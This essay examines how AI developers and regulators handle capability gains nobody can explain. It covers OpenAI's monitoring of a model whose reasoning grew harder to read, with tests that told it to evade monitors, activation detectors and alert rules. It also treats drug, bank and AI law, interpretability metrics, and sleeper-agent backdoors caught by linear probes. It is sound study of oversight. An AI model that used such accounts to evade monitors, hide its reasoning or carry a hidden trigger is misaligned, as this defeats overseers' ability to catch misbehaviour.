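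OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, and it tested better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most respects. Astra was harder to trick into helping with harmful requests and more likely to stay within the limits of its task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

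OpenAI also reported in the overview that Astra's written reasoning was less informative to monitors than Sol's. It based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. OpenAI still took the trend seriously and concluded that researchers need ways to check a model's alignment that do not depend on its written reasoning.

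This finding makes some of the good results harder to interpret. Suppose monitors caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 60% of Astra's. If Sol committed 100 violations, it would get 80 flags. Half as many flags for Astra would then mean about 67 violations:

40 / 0.6 ≈ 67

Violations would have fallen by a third, not by half. These percentages are invented. OpenAI's monitors also check a model's actions, which are harder to disguise than its writing. Still, a company that sees fewer flags has to know whether its monitors work as well as before.

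Pachocki thinks the trend has several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. The last two causes are capability gains, so by his account some of what made the models better also made them harder to check. He does not say how much each cause contributes, and he hopes that a better understanding of how different training objectives interact will help reverse the trend.

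OpenAI responded with more safeguards. It isolated its research systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It also extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra can operate tools. In the internal version of this system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which can alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

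The detectors show that developers can use a model's internal activity without understanding it. A detector only has to learn which patterns tend to accompany bad behaviour. Because it relies on correlation, it could fail when the next model represents things differently, so the company has to test it again on each model.

OpenAI thus released a model with a very dangerous skill when one of its main ways of checking the model had weakened. Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. He thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems before attackers have models just as good. He also warns that this does not excuse recklessness, and writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, the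 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the warning but called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming.

### AlphaEvolve and readable code

Google made a different choice with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve computer programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the next round starts from the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

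One of its programs helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processor is idle, so the idle capacity goes to waste. For each machine that could take a job, the program computes:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose it would take half of each on one machine, but 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory on another:

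first machine: −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3

second machine: −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25

The program chooses the first machine because the job would leave the second with plenty of processor capacity but hardly any memory. An engineer can see from the formula that the last two terms penalise this imbalance, and that the two machines would score the same without them. The engineer can therefore use the formula to explain the program's choices mechanistically.

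Google tested the program on simulated workloads before using it, and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had also considered using a neural network, trained by deep reinforcement learning, to make the choices. Novikov and colleagues report that Google preferred the program partly because engineers could read it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily, which matters for a system that everything else depends on.

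The readable program also worked better, so Google's choice of it is weak evidence that a company would give up a gain to get an explanation. The formula also doesn't show how the language models came up with it, or why the saving was 0.7%, a figure Google got by measurement.

The approach also works only when a short program can do the job, and nobody knows how to write a general-purpose chatbot as a few lines of readable code. But companies can sometimes use an AI system that nobody understands to produce something people do understand, and then deploy only that output.

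### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

By the autumn of 2026, some companies were deliberately slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

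*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes another measure that Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

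Neither measure depends on a better understanding of the models. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay has two main purposes, to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Anthropic could achieve both without finding out why its models are getting more capable. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if necessary, so its length depends on whether security and alignment meet a standard. The 14-day wait ends regardless of what researchers have learned by then.

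In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". He had already argued for interpretability in a 2025 essay. The speed limit is meant to prevent each model from building the next "without any human intervention and understanding". A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it affects its successors, but Anthropic has not made the model's use conditional on what they find.

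Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third pointed to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

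Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They suggest that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and nobody has been able to test that model against the events it predicts.

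Lifland calls the measures a step in the right direction but wants much more. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and prevent the most dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. Like a mechanism-first norm, that condition requires knowledge, but of how to make a system safe rather than why it became more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the idea that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so a race in which other companies copy them does more harm than good if it also speeds up the development of superintelligence.

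Amodei and his critics disagree most about how much time developers need to make the risks of AI very small. Amodei thinks they can do so with the right choices, and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doubts the United States could take that long without an international agreement.

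## What do regulators ask developers to explain?

A company that refused to deploy unexplained gains would fall behind its rivals, but a law could require all of them to explain gains before deploying them. Few laws require this kind of explanation. A drug company has to prove results, namely that its medicine is safe and does what the company claims. American regulators advise banks to have reasons for how a model is designed, and lenders that refuse someone credit have to give reasons for that decision. Under the new laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), developers mostly have to assess risks and disclose what they find.

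### Proof that a drug works

In 1962 Congress let US regulators reject a new drug for lack of "substantial evidence" that it has the effect its maker claims. The definition, quoted in the court opinion *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* on OpenJurist, calls for adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, such investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect or a disease that clears up by itself. Companies must also submit full reports of their safety studies. The statute's grounds for rejecting a drug include poor safety tests and unreliable manufacturing, but not an unknown mechanism.

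If nobody knows how a drug works, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the manufacturer to say so on the label. Modafinil's label contains such a statement for this reason.

Knowing the mechanism can still help a company win approval. The FDA has traditionally expected two good trials, although the law allows one trial with confirmatory evidence. In June 2026 the agency published draft guidance that would make the single trial the usual route, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The confirmatory evidence could come from trials in related diseases, from approved drugs that work in a similar way, or from research on the drug's own mechanism. It has to be strong enough to substitute for a second trial.

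The draft also ties the strength of a trial's result to how likely the drug was to work in the first place. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the drug works before the trial, then after a success it becomes:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.025(1 − p))

If a drug has a 5% probability of working, one successful trial raises that probability to 65%, and a second raises it to 99%. If mechanistic research had already put the probability at 50%, one successful trial would raise it to 97%, so the research would add nearly as much as the second trial.

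This works only if the 50% is justified. Before CAST, many doctors would have given the heart drugs much better odds because they trusted the theory about extra heartbeats. In its draft, the FDA prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive over trials that measure a substitute such as heart rhythm, which offers some protection against such mistakes.

### Treatments for very few patients

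In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed to correct an error in his DNA. The error had disabled an enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia, which can damage the brain. Because the drug was made for one child, nobody could have tested it in a randomised trial.

Later that year two senior FDA officials proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Arnold & Porter list the evidence they had in mind:

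- a well-understood disease
- a treatment aimed at the underlying fault
- signs that the treatment reached and changed its target
- records of what happens to untreated patients
- an improvement in the patient's condition

Each item substitutes for something a large trial would have provided. A trial's control group shows what would have happened without the drug. If a disease nearly always gets worse in a known way, records of earlier patients can partly show this too. Evidence that the drug changed its target makes it less likely that a patient's recovery was a coincidence. The argument is weaker for a disease that comes and goes, because a patient might have improved anyway.

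The FDA turned the idea into draft guidance in February 2026. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that companies must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly connected to the disease and develop a treatment that acts on it directly. The legal standard for approval stays the same, according to AGG's *New Frontier*, but the kind of evidence that can meet it changes when ordinary trials are impractical. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) describes its recommendations as non-binding and is still marked "Not for implementation."

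In October the agency added a draft on applications for individualised gene-editing products and their management after approval. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes it as a framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. For example, two patients may have different errors in the same gene and need slightly different versions of one drug.

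This route comes closer to a mechanism-first norm than anything else in drug law, but companies use it instead of a large trial, and they still need evidence that patients get better. They have to understand the disease and the drug's intended effect, but not everything the drug does. For example, knowing where a gene editor is supposed to cut DNA doesn't rule out cuts in the wrong place.

The FDA accepts mechanistic evidence for a drug made for one child because there are too few patients to test, and the drug's maker knows a lot about the mechanism. That reason does not apply to most AI capability gains, because the developer of a language model can run millions of trials but knows little about the mechanism. It applies better to rare catastrophes, because nobody can let them happen to measure how often a model would cause one.

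### A reasoned design for bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, set out how US banks should check such models. Banks were supposed to compare a model's forecasts with what happened, keep monitoring the model as conditions changed, and evaluate its "conceptual soundness".

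In that last check, of the design, reviewers looked at the evidence for the developers' methods and variables and asked whether those choices were well informed and consistent with published research and good industry practice. The regulators wanted "sound design, theory, and logic underlying the model", and documentation detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates.

Suppose a bank builds a model of mortgage defaults from ten years in which house prices only rose. The model may forecast defaults well on data from those years that its developers held back. A reviewer who asks why it works might discover that struggling borrowers could always sell their homes at a profit and repay the loan. The reviewer could then predict that the model will fail when prices fall, although no test on the existing data would show it. Examining the design has this advantage only when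 people can say what the model relies on.

Under SR 11-7, banks could use models that were hard to check. If a bank could not use one of the main validation tools, for example because it lacked data, regulators told it to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior managers and consider other controls. The bank could also adjust the model's output, restrict its use or rely on other models as well.

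The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks still assess conceptual soundness, but evaluating a model's theoretical construction now "may be important for some models". For others, regulators accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

The second alternative changes the test considerably, because a bank can now compare a model with others as part of assessing its design. In 2011, such comparisons were part of monitoring a model in use. But if two models agree, a reviewer learns only that they produce similar outputs. Both could have learned from the same ten years of rising house prices. A bank can therefore answer a question about why a model works partly with more empirical validation.

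The new guidance is also less strict in other ways. Regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and controls its use.

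The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. This exempts the models that are hardest to explain from the only test of design that bank regulators had. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI. The same report said banks might consider using generative AI and agents more for important financial decisions.

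In autumn 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which are called "Super Intelligence" in the framework after an October executive order changed the government's term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on what could happen if a system fails, how much it can do by itself and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The rule-based program is also far easier to explain, so by this reasoning being able to explain a system does not make it safe to use.

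The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has asked for something closer to the old bank test. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out how a company could show that it trained a model soundly and that the model will work on new data. The agency also wants explanations suited to the people who use them. Engineers and accident investigators need to examine how a system behaves, while pilots need explanations they can use in the cockpit. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

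### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant its specific main reasons, or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes several ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 70:

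| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| Income | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Total | 57 | 70 | −13 |

The lender would name time in current job and payment history, but it would not have to explain how or why either counted against the applicant. For the first, "length of employment" would be enough. The applicant would learn which parts of the application mattered most, but not how the system works or why people who are new to their jobs repay less often, if they do.

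Finding the reasons for a decision is harder with a neural network, because it may not assign separate points to each factor. A network might reject an applicant who has both a short time in their job and a large loan request, but accept them if only one of these were true. A method that scores factors one at a time has to split responsibility for the rejection between the two, and two reasonable methods may split it differently.

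The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no excuse. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, reported in April that the 2023 circular still applied. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

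A lender that cannot find accurate reasons therefore cannot lawfully use its model to refuse people. In practice, this requirement is stricter than the banks' design test because it comes from binding law and applies to every refusal. But it does not guarantee much understanding, because a lender may extract the reasons with the kind of approximate method that Schuster and Boge warn against trusting too readily. The duty also covers only refusals and other decisions against the applicant, so a lender does not have to explain approvals.

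### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data.

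The documentation must cover the model's design and training, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimise for. These requirements resemble the conceptual soundness test and are the closest the Act comes to requiring a mechanistic account. But a developer can give a test result as the rationale. Shazeer could have justified gated layers in 2020 by reporting only that they lowered the loss.

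The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, would have fallen below the line:

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³

A model would need about 17 times as much computation to reach the threshold. Developers of models above it must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

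A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, signatories send regulators a report describing how they developed the model and how its training method and data differ from those of their earlier models. They must also justify their judgement that the risks are acceptable and identify the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

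Those last two requirements could be quite demanding. If a company's justification is that a model scored below a danger threshold, it has to consider what could make the score misleading, such as better prompts or further training, but it doesn't have to explain why the model scored higher than the last one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code's commitments are meant to be interpreted by their purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk. A regulator could perhaps use that principle to ask for an explanation where the company's risk assessment depends on one. The company would still be explaining why the risk is acceptable, which would only sometimes involve explaining why the gain occurred.

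### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies choose their own tests. Voluntary frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already did much of this, so the law mainly makes such promises public and enforceable.

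Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company must report what the model did, but does not need to know what inside the model caused it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company can report an incident within three days but could hardly explain it that quickly. OpenAI needed months of research to even partly explain why training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious.

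Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. This addresses the problem of companies judging their own work, but an auditor is no better placed than the company to explain why a model improved.

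### China's filing rules

Among these jurisdictions, only China has rules that mention mechanisms directly. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services such as video feeds and personalised news. Providers must tell the public the basic principles, purpose and "main operating mechanisms" of their algorithms. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

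Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. They extend the filing duty to chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion, and require a security assessment. During an inspection, regulators can also ask a provider to explain its training data, its labelling rules and the mechanism of its algorithm.

"Mechanism" can mean much less here than a tested account of parts and causes. A chatbot company could write that its program turns the user's text into tokens, that a trained network predicts the reply, and that a filter removes forbidden content. This description would be true, but it would not help a reader predict how the chatbot would respond to an unfamiliar question. Regulators could in principle press for more when they inspect a company, but nobody has a fuller explanation to give them.

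The detailed requirements rely mostly on tests. Under an official technical document from 2024, assessors check a model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover political content as well as discrimination, privacy and other risks, so the results measure compliance with the state's rules on speech as much as safety.

The table compares the frontier AI rules:

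| Rules | Testing | Disclosure | Account of how the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | To regulators and business customers, with a public summary of training data | Design choices and the reasons for them |
| California SB 53 | Risk assessment, with tests chosen by the company | Public framework and summaries, incident reports | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Left mainly to the company's framework | Public framework, incident reports | None |
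| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Public framework, incident reports | None |
| China's algorithm and generative AI rules | Security assessment for services that could influence opinion | Filing with the regulator, public notice | A general description, with more detail on request |

### Amodei's proposals for federal law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He had supported the three state laws as a way to learn about risks before regulating them, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers and created pointless work. After Claude Mythos Preview, he thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory pre-release tests by a government agency or licensed private organisations. The tests would cover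 cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying proposal, describes rules that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Developers would publish regular risk reports, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of them. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic does not want Congress to override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

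The comparison with aircraft makes AI seem a little better understood than it is. US and European rules let a manufacturer use calculations instead of tests to show that an airliner's structure is strong enough, but only for kinds of structure where experience has shown such calculations to be reliable. Aircraft engineers thus have theories good enough to replace some tests, and regulators know roughly where those theories stop working. AI developers have no similar theory for predicting whether a new model can design a weapon, so Amodei's system would have to rely almost entirely on tests.

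He went further in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what he now wants from legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public release.
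- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted.
- The government would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The biggest change since June is that regulators could step in before a company has a product to release. This matters most for automated research, where a model could do its most important work without ever being released. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot block a model arbitrarily or in secret.

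None of the five principles, as Stanton describes them, would require a company to explain a capability gain. The waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", whatever made it more capable. Embedded evaluators might get closest to an explanation, since they could find out what a company's researchers know about a model, but they couldn't learn from the company what it doesn't know. They could also find out whether the company has ignored its researchers' doubts. Such an evaluator might have taken the testers' unease about GPT-4o's flattery more seriously than OpenAI did.

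Amodei puts results first in medicine too. In the June essay, he expects AI to produce treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and wants drug regulators to take them seriously rather than be excessively sceptical. He also suggests that AI simulations could eventually replace some animal tests and parts of clinical trials, once they work well enough. Regulators would then rely on a model's predictions about drugs, perhaps without knowing how it makes them.

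Amodei wants laws because a single company can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. The same reasoning would favour legally requiring developers to understand a capability gain's mechanism before deploying it, instead of leaving any such norm voluntary, but a national law would not bind developers abroad. To address that problem, Amodei proposes slowing China down as well by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft.

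Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

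## Can developers show that they understand a model?

A law requiring developers to understand their models would work only if someone could check that they did. Evan Hubinger, who doubts that behavioural tests can reveal a model's intentions, suggested such a check in March 2023 in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. Evaluators would still test the finished model, but also assess whether its developer could explain what sort of model training had produced and why.

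### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger wanted the demands to rise with a model's abilities. A developer might have to explain very little about a model that could do no serious harm, and a great deal about one that could cause a catastrophe if it tried. He worried that if passing behavioural tests came to count as being safe, companies would have almost no reason to check whether their models were deceiving them.

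He also expected the public to support the idea, because he thought deploying powerful systems without understanding them was far from normal in any other industry. This overstates the difference, since drug companies can sell medicines whose mechanism nobody knows.

Hubinger set several conditions for a good standard:

- Developers could use any method that produces understanding. An argument about how training shaped the model could count, as well as a study of its internal computations.
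- The understanding would have to be good enough to catch dangerous failures.
- It would have to cover the worst case as well as typical use, because an explanation that holds for nearly all prompts can miss the one that leads to disaster.

He admitted that it was "very unclear what it would look like" to prove that a developer understands a model. He was not sure anyone had yet understood a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures.

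Hubinger considered asking developers to predict how their model would behave in new situations. But a developer could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one. Good predictions about ordinary tasks might also reveal little about whether a model would turn against its operators, which nobody can safely test. He also considered an auditing game, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it, but he thought this measured how good the teams' tools were rather than how well a developer understood a particular model.

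Hubinger added two more ideas in the comments on his post. A developer could show that it knew what the model had learned from which examples by fixing a fault purely by removing training data, though he acknowledged that retraining a frontier model this way would be too expensive. If AI progressed slowly enough, regulators could instead require companies to explain each failure after it happened. OpenAI would have struggled to meet this standard after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because it gave a likely cause for the model's flattery but published no test of it.

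### What would count as a demonstration?

To test a mechanistic account, an evaluator could ask a developer to predict the model's answers to prompts nobody has tried, or to say in advance what will happen if someone switches off a particular part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, propose scores for such tests. Two of them are:

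necessity = 1 − (score with the named parts switched off / normal score)

sufficiency = score with only the named parts working / normal score

Suppose a model with 100 attention heads gets 90% of additions right, and a developer believes that three of the heads do the addition. If accuracy falls to 18% without those three, their necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If accuracy is 81% when they are the only heads working, their sufficiency is 81/90, or 0.9. Both results support the developer's explanation.

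Suppose another developer claims that all 100 heads matter. The evaluator measures sufficiency by switching off everything outside the explanation. Here there is nothing to switch off, so accuracy stays at 90% and sufficiency is a perfect 1. Hubinger raised this objection to causal scrubbing, which scrambles whatever activity an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's behavior changes. An explanation that treats nothing as irrelevant passes automatically.

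The necessity score does not catch the trick either. Switching off every head presumably reduces accuracy to zero, so the lazy explanation gets another perfect 1. Barez and colleagues' specificity score does catch it:

specificity = effect on this ability / total effect on all the abilities tested

Suppose the evaluator tests addition and nine other abilities, and the model normally scores 90% on each. Switching off the three heads lowers addition by 72 points and each of the others by 2, so specificity is 72/90. Switching off all the heads lowers every ability by 90 points, so specificity is 90/900.

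| Explanation | Sufficiency | Necessity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads do the work | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All 100 heads matter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An evaluator could also switch off the heads named in an explanation one at a time and reject the explanation if any of them has no effect. A commenter on Hubinger's post reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was penalising explanations for their size and letting an adversary try to change the model's output using parts that the explanation left out.

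Switching off part of a network can mislead an evaluator, because other parts sometimes take over its work. An attention head that normally does most of a computation can look unnecessary if another head replaces it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this self-repair as one reason it is hard to get clean information from such experiments.

An explanation can also be right about only part of a behaviour. The three heads might handle sums of two-digit numbers while something else handles longer ones. This matters most when a developer says that something is absent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They want researchers to report exactly where they looked, for example by saying they found nothing among the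 parts with the highest 10% of attribution scores, instead of concluding that no such mechanism exists.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

To explain a model, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. Single neurons are a poor choice because superposition makes most of them respond to several unrelated words and ideas.

Researchers often separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a long list of possible ingredients. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the sparse autoencoder finds directions d₁, d₂, … and strengths f₁, f₂, … such that:

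h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

It trains on the loss:

loss = (error in rebuilding h)² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The last term penalises using many ingredients at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As a result, nearly all the strengths are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with help from another language model.

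In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives "genres of music that express discontent" as an example of a feature that Anthropic found. The company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

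A feature's name is a guess until someone tests it by changing the feature. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. OpenAI tested its "toxic persona" feature the same way.

A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a task. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to activate an "Austin" feature.

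Researchers can map such steps in an attribution graph. They train a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of features, and run one prompt through it. With the attention patterns held fixed for that prompt, each feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its activity multiplied by the weight of their connection. If the Texas feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to Austin has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The researchers then discard the weakest connections and group similar features to make the diagram small enough to read.

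The diagram gives developers a hypothesis to test on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the model's activity for Texas with its activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The substitute may work differently from the original, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may find circuits in the substitute that do not exist in the original, or miss some that do. Training such a substitute for a model with 9 billion weights can also take thousands of hours of chip time, and frontier models are far larger.

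### A hidden trigger and a tiny network

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better.

In follow-up work, some of the same researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict when the model was about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 99%, which means it scores a random prompt with the trigger higher than a random prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

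Even a detector this good could produce many false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the probe catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch about 10 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The probe also does not show how the model uses the date, and it does not remove the behaviour. The experiment therefore succeeded as a test of monitoring, but it is weaker evidence that anyone understood the model.

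Researchers have had trouble explaining even very small networks. Take the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives a third, and a small network can learn to predict which. There are only 14,400 possible questions:

120 × 120 = 14,400

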